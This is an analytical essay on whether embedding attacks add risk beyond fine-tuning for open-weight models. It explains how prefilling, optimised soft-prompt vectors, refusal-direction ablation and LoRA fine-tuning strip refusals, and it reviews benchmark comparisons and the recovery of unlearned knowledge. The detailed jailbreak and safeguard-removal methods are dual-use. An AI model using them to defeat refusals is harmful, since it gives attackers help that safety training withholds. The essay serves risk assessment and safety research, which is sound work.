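# Whether embedding attacks add risk beyond fine-tuning for open-weight language models

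## What would it mean for an embedding attack to add risk?

Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight language model. Before release, most developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the parameters can undo that training. A fine-tuning attack trains the model a little further until it stops refusing. Refusal ablation removes the model's internal refusal signal. An embedding attack leaves the parameters unchanged and feeds the model optimised vectors of numbers in place of words. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) presented the embedding attack as a threat specific to open models and judged it better than fine-tuning on success rate, speed and the quality of the resulting text.

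A better attack method doesn't necessarily add risk, though. Someone who can run an embedding attack on an open-weight model already has the weights that a fine-tuning attack would change. If fine-tuning would get that person the same harmful help, the newer embedding attack adds no risk.

### Tokens, weights and refusals

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of typically several thousand numbers, in a table. Ordinary text can therefore only give the model vectors from that table. But the model can process any vector of the right length, including vectors that match no word in any language, and an embedding attack exploits this.

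A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, including the embedding table, and they stay the same from one request to the next. Activations are the temporary numbers that the model computes from a particular input. The model uses them to compute a probability for each possible next token, then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Someone who has the weights can also compute gradients, which show how to nudge a number to make a chosen output more likely. Fine-tuning nudges the weights, whereas an embedding attack keeps them frozen and nudges the input vectors.

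Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards. Developers then train the model much more briefly, rewarding helpful answers to ordinary requests and refusals of harmful ones. Refusal training mainly changes how the model responds to a request, and the facts it would need for an answer stay in the weights.

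In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to refuse maths. The model had solved 93.9% of a set of grade-school maths problems before this training, and it refused 95.5% of them afterwards. When they fine-tuned it again on ordinary questions with proper answers, it went back to solving the problems with little loss of accuracy. This suggests, but doesn't quite prove, that the model had kept its knowledge all along, since the second fine-tuning could in principle have taught it some maths afresh.

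A test by Schwinn and colleagues avoids that doubt, because an embedding attack trains nothing into the weights. They attacked a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books, which is a more ambitious aim than refusal. The original model answered 34.5% of 55 Harry Potter questions correctly and the altered one 3.6%. With optimised vectors in its input the altered model reached 30.9%, although the optimisation never had access to the answers. (The attack got several tries at each question and the original model only one, which flatters the attack somewhat.)

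### Who can change what

Someone who holds the weights runs the model on a machine they choose, while the user of a hosted model reaches it through the operator's service, which normally accepts text, files or images and keeps the weights private.

| What the attacker changes | Weight holder | Hosted user |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the request | Yes | Yes |
| Start of the model's answer (prefilling) | Yes | Only where the service allows it |
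| Input vectors | Yes, freely | Only indirectly, through text, files or images |
| Activations | Yes | No |
| Weights | Yes | Only through a fine-tuning service, if the operator offers one |

The operator of a hosted model can also screen requests and answers with separate filters, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. As Casper and colleagues point out, a developer can ship such filters with open weights, but a user can easily switch them off. The developer also cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

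Someone who holds the weights can use every attack in the table, so showing that embedding attacks work is very little evidence that they add risk. A user of a hosted model cannot run an embedding attack directly, but it is unclear whether something learned from running one on an open model could carry over to the hosted model.

### Marginal risk

This framing comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which addressed whether developers should release weights at all. In that debate, one side would show that an open model could produce dangerous information, and the other would reply that the same information was on the internet. The paper proposed measuring marginal risk, meaning how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow.

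The framework by Kapoor and colleagues has six steps. An analyst first identifies the threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining assumptions. They assessed seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the analyses incomplete.

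They also worked through two cases. They found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. That judgement was about the models of early 2024, and they expected such judgements to change as models became more capable. They found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without consent, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and non-experts could then use the fine-tuned model far more easily than photo-editing software.

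The choice of baseline does most of the work in this method, and the framework leaves it open. For embedding attacks the useful baseline is narrower than web search. The model is already public, and the comparison is between an attacker who has every route and the same attacker without this one. Let S be the set of routes available, B the attacker's budget of money, computing, time and skill, and W(S, B) the worst harm that the attacker can reach within that budget using any of the routes, alone or together. The marginal risk of embedding attacks is then

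M(B) = W(S, B) − W(S without embedding attacks, B).

It cannot fall below zero, because an attacker can always ignore an option.

In a hypothetical example, an attacker wants answers to 100 questions that a model refuses, and the number of usable answers is a proxy for harm. Rewording the questions costs $1 and yields 30 usable answers. Fine-tuning costs $40 and makes the model comply with 98 requests, and 90 of the answers are usable. An embedding attack costs $5 and makes the model comply with all 100, but only 85 of the answers are usable. Combining these methods yields no additional usable answers.

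| Attacker's situation | Best result with every route | Best result without embedding attacks | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50, everything works | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| $10, so fine-tuning is too expensive | 85 | 30 | 55 |
| $50, but only enough skill for rewording or an embedding attack | 85 | 30 | 55 |
| $50, but a safeguard holds fine-tuning to 20 usable answers | 85 | 30 | 55 |
| $10, and someone has published a fine-tuned copy for free download | 90 | 90 | 0 |

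In the top row, the embedding attack has a perfect success rate but adds no risk, because the attacker does slightly better by fine-tuning. It would add no risk with 90 usable answers either. An embedding attack adds risk in practice if it is cheaper than the alternatives for an attacker short of money, takes less skill, or works on a model where the other methods fail.

The bottom row makes it harder to argue that an embedding attack adds risk because it is cheap or takes little skill. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sorts potential attackers into four tiers: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources close to a developer's own. It stresses that the tiers interact, because a more capable group can strip a model's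 safeguards once and publish the result for everyone, so ordinary users need not modify anything. A cheap or easy attack therefore has to be compared with downloading that modified model, which costs the user almost nothing.

A marginal risk of zero is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the figure depends on the defences in place and an analyst has to recalculate it whenever they change. In the top row, the attacker loses no answers without the embedding attack and only 5 without fine-tuning, because each method covers for the other. Without either method, the attacker loses 60. A developer who ignored embedding attacks because they added nothing, and then blocked fine-tuning, would find that embedding attacks now added 55.

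It also does not measure the danger of releasing the model, which could be large even if embedding attacks add nothing to it. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework cannot settle a release decision, because it does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up over time to a substantial increase in total risk.

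### What an attack success rate measures

The definition needs a measure of harm, but papers usually report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of harmful requests that a judge counts as fulfilled by the attacked model. The judge may be a person, another language model, or a simple search for refusal phrases such as "I can't assist".

The choice of judge can change an attack's measured success rate almost completely. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models with eight jailbreak attacks, which use inputs meant to get a model past its refusals. One attack, which translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, succeeded 96.0% of the time when success meant that the response contained no refusal phrase. Under a judge that also assessed whether the answer was specific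 and convincing, the rate was 2.7%. Of the 50 responses they read from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into English. Each such false positive raises the measured success rate, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes.

Measured success also depends on the number of tries. Researchers commonly count a request as fulfilled if any one of K attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so an attack that works once in a hundred tries has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90. Schwinn and colleagues mostly report a cumulative rate of this kind for embedding attacks, testing each attack 20 times during optimisation and counting any success. An earlier version of their work says that repeated prompting during optimisation raised a success rate from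 68.5% to 100%. The cumulative rate is arguably the right one for a weight holder, who can try as often as they like, but comparing it with another method's single-attempt rate is unfair.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and the judge measures that quantity accurately. Otherwise, it is like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. They analyze only attacks through prompts and say that attacks on weights would need a different set-up, so a comparison between embedding attacks and fine-tuning must meet at least these two conditions, and probably others.

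StrongREJECT is an attempt at a better measure. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, collected 313 forbidden requests and had a language model rate each response on whether it refused, how specific it was and how convincing it was. Specificity and convincingness start as ratings from 1 to 5, which they rescale to run from 0 to 1. The score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

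where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A response with ratings of 4 and 3 scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. A refusal scores 0, and so does compliant nonsense. Against human ratings of 1,361 responses, counting non-refusals overstated success by 0.48 on average on the 0-to-1 scale. StrongREJECT was off by 0.01.

A high StrongREJECT score is good evidence that an attack has removed refusals without making the answers much worse, but it cannot show that the answers exceed the web-search baseline that Kapoor and colleagues had in mind. Souly and colleagues deliberately chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that judges could check the responses and the dataset itself would not reveal harmful information. A model can therefore score close to 1 while giving an attacker little that a search engine would not.

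Answers can also be fluent, specific and wrong. Nikolić and colleagues define the jailbreak tax as the share of normal accuracy that a model's answers lose once an attack gets past its refusals. On maths problems, the tax reached 92% for one attack that repeatedly rewrote the prompt, but was small for fine-tuning. They did not find a lower tax in larger models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that stronger models lost less. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, while the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. The two results may be compatible, because most of the jailbreaks in the later study hide the request in a cipher, and stronger models are better at decoding ciphers.

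Neither study tested embedding attacks. Schwinn and colleagues checked that their attacked models produced fluent text in reply to harmful requests, but acknowledge that they did not check whether the replies were correct. Their experiments therefore measure the equivalent of the 100 in the invented example, but not the 85.

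## How does each route remove a model's refusals?

Since a language model writes one token at a time, the probability that it answers a request x with the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₘ is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁).

Refusals usually appear in the first few tokens. For example, a model trained to refuse maths, like the one Nikolić and colleagues built, might begin its answer to "What is 17 × 24?" with "I can't" 99% of the time and with "Sure" 1% of the time. But if the answer already begins "Sure, the answer is", the most likely next token may well be "408", because refusals rarely follow those words in ordinary text. Several of the attacks work by getting the model past those first tokens.

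Prefilling is the simplest route. Someone who runs a model on their own machine controls all the text it processes, including its own answer, so they can start the answer with a few compliant words and let the model continue. This takes no gradients, training data or search. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, used the same opening for every request. Prefilling sets only the first few words of the answer. It leaves the model's internal refusal signal in place, and the model can still refuse a sentence later. This may partly explain why prefilling was much less effective than refusal ablation in Kuo et al.'s tests on an 8-billion-parameter model.

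### Embedding attacks

An embedding attack makes a compliant opening likely without changing the words of the request. Schwinn and colleagues add k extra vectors after the embedded request and adjust them until the model assigns a high probability to a target such as "Sure, the answer is". Write e for the embeddings of the request, v for the k extra vectors together and y for the target opening. The attack minimises the cross-entropy loss

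L(e, v, y) = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | e, v, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁),

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model opens its answer with the target. If the three tokens of a short target have probabilities 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9, the loss is about 5.4, and the model would open that way roughly once in 220 tries. If the attack raises the probabilities to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, the loss falls to 0.17 and the model opens that way about 85% of the time.

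The gradient ∇L shows how fast the loss would rise with each of the numbers in v. At each step the attack moves every number by a fixed distance α in the direction that lowers the loss:

v ← v − α · sign(∇L).

The sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative. If three entries are 0.003, −12 and 0.4, the corresponding numbers in v change by −α, +α and −α, so one very steep entry cannot dominate the step. Schwinn and colleagues also tried ordinary gradient descent, a rescaled version and one with momentum, which carries over part of the previous step. They chose the signed version because it was the most stable. They update all k vectors at once, without limiting how far the vectors move from the embeddings of real tokens. The embeddings of the request stay unchanged because, according to an earlier version of the paper, changing them risks degrading the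 text the model writes.

An individual attack minimises L(eⁱ, v, yⁱ) for a single request i, so a hundred requests take a hundred optimisations. A universal attack looks for one v that works well on average over N requests,

minimise over v: (1/N) Σᵢ L(eⁱ, v, yⁱ),

and the attacker can then attach the same vectors to new requests. This makes the universal attack the fairer comparison with fine-tuning, where the attacker also pays once and reuses the result.

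Neither individual nor universal attacks need an example of a harmful answer. The target covers only the opening, and the model has to produce the rest, so the loss is a proxy for how harmful the full answer will be. It is a decent proxy, since lower loss went with more toxic responses in a universal attack on Llama 2. But more freedom to lower the loss can make the answers worse. In the Harry Potter test, individual attacks got the right answer to 25.5% of the questions with one extra vector, but only 20% with 20 vectors. Universal attacks did better with both one vector (30.9%) and 20 (25.5%). Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. With many free vectors and only one question, the optimisation can force the opening in ways that spoil the rest of the answer.

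Their evaluation complicates any comparison between the routes because it combined every embedding attack with prefilling. To test an attack, they gave the model the request, the optimised vectors and the target opening, and let it continue from there. The success rates therefore reflect the combined effect of the vectors and the opening. The vectors presumably account for much of the success, since they stay in the model's input and can influence every later token. Still, prefilling requires no optimisation, and the proper baseline for an embedding attack would be the same opening without the vectors.

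### Refusal ablation

Refusal ablation targets the internal signal that leads to a refusal. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each token position has a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding and to which each layer adds its output. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction in the residual stream that largely controlled whether it refused.

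To find the direction, they ran a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream. For a given layer and token position, let μ be the average vector over the harmful instructions and ν the average over the harmless ones. The difference-of-means vector is

r = μ − ν,

and r̂ is the same vector scaled to length 1. Each combination of layer and position gives one candidate. They chose among the candidates with a separate set of instructions, looking for one that stopped refusals when they deleted it, caused refusals when they added it, and otherwise changed the model's behaviour as little as possible.

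To delete the direction from an activation x, they subtract the part of x that points along it:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx).

In two dimensions, let r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 10). Then r̂ᵀx = 3 + 8 = 11, and x′ = (5, 10) − 11 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.6, 1.2), which has no component along r̂. A real residual stream has thousands of dimensions, and the operation removes only one, at every layer and position. Conversely, adding r to one model's activations made it refuse to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

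An attacker can also write the deletion permanently into the weights. For every matrix W whose output goes into the residual stream, the edit is

W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW.

After this edit, no layer can add anything along r̂, and Arditi and colleagues show that this is equivalent to deleting the direction at run time. The method needs harmful instructions but doesn't need harmful answers or gradients. Kuo and colleagues use a variant that edits one layer at a time, with adjustable strength.

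*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) casts doubt on the idea that refusal comes down to one direction. It computes a separate direction for each of several sets of requests, but it removes each one with the same projection formula, so the disagreement is more about how models represent refusal than about how ablation works.

Attacks through the input may suppress the same signal. Arditi and colleagues tested a meaningless-looking suffix that makes a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters comply with harmful instructions. Across 128 harmful instructions, the suffix reduced activation along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless instructions, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The parts of the model that contribute most to the direction shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix. The extra vectors in an embedding attack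 are also a suffix, so they plausibly work similarly. But the experiment tested only one suffix on one small model and did not include embedding attacks.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning minimises almost the same loss as a universal embedding attack, but over the weights θ. Given N pairs of a request xⁱ and an answer yⁱ, the training loss is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log p_θ(yⁱⱼ | xⁱ, yⁱ₁, …, yⁱⱼ₋₁).

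To restore the maths model, for instance, the pairs would be maths questions with worked answers. An embedding attack targets only the opening of an answer, whereas fine-tuning normally uses complete answers and so can also add new information to the model. Kuo and colleagues point out, though, that attackers often fine-tune just to remove refusals.

Updating all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many people use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a weight matrix W with d_out rows and d_in columns, LoRA keeps W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B with R columns and A with R rows. The new matrix is

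W′ = W + BA,

usually with a constant scaling factor in front of BA. The rank R is small, often 8 or 16. The product BA is as large as W, but the attacker trains only R × (d_in + d_out) numbers.

Permanent refusal ablation is a rank-1 LoRA update to each edited matrix. The edit W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW, where r̂ is the unit vector along the refusal direction, has the form W + BA, with B = −r̂ and A = r̂ᵀW. The attacker calculates this update from average activations instead of training it.

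### An embedding attack is also a weight change

The embedding table, which is part of the weights, has V rows, one for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose an embedding attack has produced k vectors. The attacker appends them to the table as rows V + 1 to V + k and adds k new tokens for those rows to the tokenizer. A request followed by the new tokens then gives the first layer the same numbers as the embedding attack did. The later layers are unchanged, so the model's output probabilities are identical.

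Some models use the same table to choose output tokens, so the attacker must stop these models from generating the invented tokens. The new rows also do nothing unless the invented tokens are in the input, so the software that formats requests must add them each time. Neither requirement is much of an obstacle to someone who controls both the model and the software. The same argument applies to individual attacks, except that the table needs k new rows for each request.

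A weight change can therefore reproduce any embedding attack. Under the earlier definition, the marginal risk M of embedding attacks is zero if the attacker has an unlimited budget and nothing restricts changes to the weights. Embedding attacks can in turn reproduce any text attack. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) note in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that every text prompt is also a soft prompt, their term for a prompt of freely chosen vectors. In a text prompt, those vectors are rows of the embedding table. The same is true of the words in prefilling.

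This is a somewhat weak point in fine-tuning's favor, since the obvious way to find the k new rows is to run an embedding attack. One could equally call the procedure fine-tuning restricted to k rows. The label matters when a developer claims that a model resists fine-tuning, because the tests behind that claim may cover only changes to the existing weights.

The equivalent weight change is tiny. In an 8-billion-parameter model with 4,096-dimensional embeddings, such as Llama 3 8B, 20 vectors contain 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers. A light LoRA of rank 8 might adapt only two matrices in each layer, one of size 4,096 × 4,096 and one of size 1,024 × 4,096. It would have 8 × 8,192 + 8 × 5,120 = 106,496 numbers per layer, or about 3.4 million across the model's 32 layers. A heavier LoRA of rank 16 on all seven large matrices in each layer would have 1,310,720 per layer, or about 42 million in total.

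| Change to the model or its input | Numbers the attacker has to find |
|---|---|
| Refusal direction | 4,096 |
| Embedding attack with 20 vectors | 81,920 |
| LoRA, rank 8, two matrices per layer | 3,407,872 |
| LoRA, rank 16, seven matrices per layer | 41,943,040 |
| Full fine-tuning | about 8 billion |

The 20 vectors contain about a fortieth as many numbers as the light LoRA and exactly 1/512 as many as the heavier one. However, this count is a poor guide to what a method can do. The refusal direction has the fewest numbers in the table, but deleting it permanently means changing the model's embedding table and two of the seven large matrices in every layer.

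### What extra vectors cannot do

The converse fails, because there are weight changes that no set of extra vectors can reproduce. The reason lies in attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions. For positions i and j, the model computes a score sᵢⱼ from the two activations and some fixed weight matrices. It then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

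Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ).

The output tᵢ at position i is an average of information from all the positions j, weighted by Aᵢⱼ.

Petrov and colleagues work out what happens when someone puts one extra vector v in front of the text. It adds one term to the denominator and leaves the scores between the real tokens as they were. If position i gives a share aᵢ of its attention to the extra vector, the other weights shrink in proportion:

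A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − aᵢ) Aᵢⱼ.

Say that a position's attention weights over three words are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that the extra vector takes half the attention. The weights become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the first word still gets twice as much as the second. The output of the layer becomes

t′ᵢ = aᵢ W_V v + (1 − aᵢ) tᵢ,

where W_V is another fixed weight matrix. The term W_V v does not depend on the text at all. So within this layer the vector can only weaken the normal output and push it in one fixed direction. With k vectors the push is a mixture of k fixed directions. Fine-tuning can change the matrices behind the scores, and can therefore make a position attend to different words.

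One experiment tested this on small transformers using prefix-tuning, which puts trainable vectors in front of the activations at every layer and is more expressive than adding them to the input alone. A one-layer model trained to sort digits in ascending order was 91% accurate. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort them in descending order with 85% accuracy, but prefix-tuning achieved 0% because the model still attended to the smallest digits first.

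Prefix-tuning worked much better when the model already had the skill. Petrov and colleagues trained another model on four tasks (sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one and adding two) without telling it which task to do. It picked the right one about a quarter of the time. A trained prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. In a deeper model, prefix-tuning also reached 93% on sorting followed by adding one, which combines two familiar skills, but only 1% on counting how often each digit appears, which requires a new skill. A shortage of parameters doesn't fully explain this failure. In a four-layer model, a rank-1 LoRA learned the counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trainable parameters scored 0%.

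This limitation may hardly matter to someone who wants to remove refusals. A model with refusal training has usually learned both to answer a request and to decline it, so an attack only has to select the first behaviour, much as the prefix selected one of four tasks. The limitation matters when the model lacks the knowledge or skill the attacker wants. Fine-tuning can supply it if the attacker has suitable training data, but a few extra vectors probably cannot.

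*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) shows the same limit outside attention patterns. It starts with a model pretrained to predict flips of coins whose bias could be anything, with every value equally likely. The new task is to predict flips of a coin that has one of two known biases. Optimised vectors improved the predictions but could not make them optimal, because evidence narrows the model's estimate towards a single value and no input can restrict it to two separate values. Changing the weights can alter how the model updates its estimate. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that, for a single-layer transformer with fixed weights, even a dataset of two examples that share one token can be impossible to learn by prompt tuning.

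An embedding attack may be more flexible than the formulas above suggest. Petrov and colleagues mostly studied toy models, and they analyse vectors placed before the text, whereas Schwinn and colleagues place theirs after the request. When the vectors come after the request, the activations at their positions depend on it in later layers, so the push is no longer in a fixed direction. Petrov and colleagues say that their result does not extend to this arrangement. Even when the vectors come before the text, their effect on one layer's output can change the attention pattern in the next, though in a more restricted way than fine-tuning can.

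Petrov and colleagues also construct a transformer in which a single free vector can produce any sequence of N tokens, but the vector must already encode that sequence. An attacker who could write such a vector would already have the answer and would not need the model. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the vector can produce V^N possible outputs, while a single ordinary token can produce at most V. Real models have some of this extra range. When Petrov and colleagues tried all 32,000 tokens as the first input to a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, they got 24,426 different continuations, and with one free vector they found at least 46,812.

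Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, drop the purpose-built weights. They prove that even a one-layer transformer with random weights can approximate any reasonably smooth function, given the right vectors. Each vector stores one sample of the function, and attention averages the samples closest to the query. This too is a lookup table, and it grows quickly as the error bound shrinks. For functions without abrupt jumps (Lipschitz functions) on a d-dimensional space, the bound shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(2 + d)) with n vectors. Halving it takes 4 times as many vectors in two dimensions and 2,048 times as many in 20 dimensions. The theorem doesn't contradict Petrov and colleagues, because its query is also a single token and so has no attention pattern among words for the vectors to rearrange.

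### Reachable and findable

The discussion so far concerns whether some choice of vectors or weights produces a given behaviour, but an attacker also has to find that choice with limited computing, data and time. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025), a survey, notes that the theorems on prompting guarantee that suitable vectors exist, not that training will find them. Likewise, for every embedding attack there is a weight change with the same effect, but gradient descent on a few hundred examples may never come near it, or may damage the model on the way. Some safeguards against fine-tuning exploit this difficulty by trying to make harmful behaviour hard to recover through gradient descent, even though weights that produce it still exist.

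Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best text prompt for a transformer is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. Deciding whether a good enough prompt exists is NP-complete, even for a single question with a single desired answer. These are worst-case results about specially constructed transformers, and searches for text attacks often succeed on real models. An embedding attack has an advantage over a text attack because it can follow a gradient directly, without having to land on a real token at each step. Yu and colleagues do not prove that this makes the search easy, and the loss could still have poor local minima.

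Embedding attacks add no risk beyond fine-tuning only when the attacker has an unlimited budget and nobody can block their changes to the weights. With a finite budget, an embedding attack could get a compliant answer before fine-tuning does, because it searches over fewer values. Only measurements on real models can show how often this happens.

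## Which route works best in direct comparisons, and what does it cost to compute?

Three studies have compared embedding attacks and fine-tuning on the same models, and their results conflict. Schwinn and colleagues found in 2024 that the embedding attack was slightly more successful and took much less compute. Two later studies found that fine-tuning worked better, and in one of them an embedding attack took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. The three teams used different versions of the embedding attack, measured success differently and put very different amounts of effort into tuning their attacks, which probably explains most of the conflict.

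### Success on harmful requests

Schwinn and colleagues compared a universal attack with fine-tuning on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, using HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. They optimised the attack on half of the requests and tested it on the other half. They fine-tuned a copy of the model for 50 steps on 100 dialogues containing harmful answers, and tested it on the same half as the attack. The fine-tuned model had an attack success rate of 88.8%. The universal attack reached that rate after 9 iterations and 91.6% after 20.

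The embedding attack's lead of 2.8 percentage points amounts to only roughly three requests, since HarmBench has 200 standard requests and the test half had about 100 at most. The scoring may also have helped the embedding attack, which by default had up to 20 attempts at each request, while the fine-tuned model seems to have had one. If further attempts had let the fine-tuned model succeed on a quarter of the requests it had failed (2.8 / 11.2 = 0.25), it would have matched the embedding attack.

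The fine-tuning was also fairly basic. It used a single configuration of QLoRA, which trains LoRA matrices on top of a model whose weights are stored at reduced precision. More data would probably have helped. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) later raised the number of harmful training examples for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from 64 to 3,000, and the best StrongREJECT scores rose from about 0.63 to about 0.70.

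Schwinn and colleagues did find one clear advantage for the embedding attack, whose answers were much more toxic than the fine-tuned model's. But they measured toxicity with a classifier built to detect offensive language. A calm, detailed answer to a dangerous question could score low, so the result is weak evidence of which attack gives more useful help.

Hossain and colleagues gave fine-tuning a much better chance in their benchmark, TamperBench, which has eight fine-tuning attacks and one embedding attack. It covers 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five of these are versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened against attack. Two of the fine-tuning attacks train the model on harmless text, to test whether ordinary customisation accidentally weakens refusals. The other six use harmful examples, in English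 or French, and update either all the weights or a LoRA.

Three of the harmful methods are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which adds a fixed phrase or framing to every harmful training request. The model learns to comply when a request contains that phrase or framing, so the attacker includes it in each new request. Jailbreak-tuning therefore combines a weight change with a text attack.

Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each pairing of model and fine-tuning method. A search program varied the learning rate, number of training steps, conversation format and, for LoRA, the rank. They discarded any trial in which the model lost more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They then kept the remaining trial with the highest StrongREJECT score.

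Jailbreak-tuning was usually the strongest attack. For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74. The embedding attack also raised scores on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, but Hossain and colleagues describe the increases as comparatively mild.

After a successful attack, ordinary models differed mostly in how well they could answer. Across the malicious attacks, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model refused about 10% of requests with or without instruction training, but the instruction-trained version gave slightly more specific and convincing answers. The gap was wider for the 1-billion-parameter Llama, which averaged 0.74 with instruction training and 0.57 without it on a second version of the StrongREJECT judge. The order was reversed in the Qwen3 family. At 4 billion parameters, the base version averaged 0.75 and the version with further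 training averaged 0.62, partly because the further-trained version still refused more often. These differences make it hard to rank two attacks tested on different models.

The two studies also measured different things. Suppose an attacked model complies with every request, but its answers are rated 3 out of 5 for both specificity and convincingness. The attack's success rate would be 100% under a lenient judge, but its StrongREJECT score would be 0.5. An embedding attack could therefore appear nearly perfect by the first measure and comparatively mild by the second, which is the problem Chouldechova and colleagues warned about.

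TamperBench's setup also puts the embedding attack at a disadvantage. Hossain and colleagues ran it only with fixed settings of 100 optimisation steps and 20 vectors, because they thought a search over settings would take too much compute. Schwinn and colleagues had used 200 steps on ordinary models and tested the output throughout. Picking the best of 40 trials also slightly inflates the fine-tuning scores. If chance moved each trial's score by about 0.02, the best of 40 equally good trials would on average score about 0.04 too high. That is probably too little to change the ranking, but nobody knows how much a similar search would have improved the embedding attack.

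The settings of an embedding attack could affect its success rate quite a lot. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025), a study of how fine-tuning shifts a model's safeguards, reports a success rate of only 62.5% for an embedding attack on a model that had not yet been fine-tuned, even with up to 1,000 steps. Schwinn and colleagues reached 100% with individual attacks on every model they tried. The weaker attack used ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, and the stronger one used signed steps of 0.001. If an entry of the gradient is 0.01, the first method moves the corresponding number by 0.00001 and the second by 0.001. The models and the scoring may differ too, so the optimiser might explain only part of the gap.

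Beyer (2025) argues that bugs, unusual dataset splits and undisclosed judging criteria undermine comparisons between attack studies in general. A fair test of embedding attacks against fine-tuning would give both the same computing budget, number of attempts per request and search over settings, and would use one judge for all the answers. None of the three studies does this. They also leave out refusal ablation, so they do not show whether it beats either method.

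### Recovering suppressed knowledge

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) mainly studied models trained to forget hazardous biology, which is a different safeguard from refusals. They applied eight unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and saved eight versions for each method at different stages of training. Adding one more published model brought the total to 65.

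Five of the 11 attacks on each model changed the text of the prompt. The other six were an embedding attack, a similar attack on internal activations, a method that deletes the least important weights, and three kinds of fine-tuning, one of which used harmless text. All the attacks were universal, because an attack optimised for a single multiple-choice question could simply force the model to pick the right letter.

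The original model answered 70% of the test questions correctly, and random guessing would score 25%. The best version from each forgetting method scored 24–32%. The strongest text attack raised these scores to only 27–39%. For seven of the eight methods, the strongest of the other six attacks raised the score to 57–71%. The score for the eighth method reached 36%, but that method had left the model barely able to write fluently.

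Che and colleagues found fine-tuning especially effective at restoring the knowledge. In one test, they updated all the weights once, using 64 texts about non-hazardous biology. Accuracy on the hazardous questions rose by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. One update on unrelated texts could hardly have taught the model so much, so the model probably still had the knowledge.

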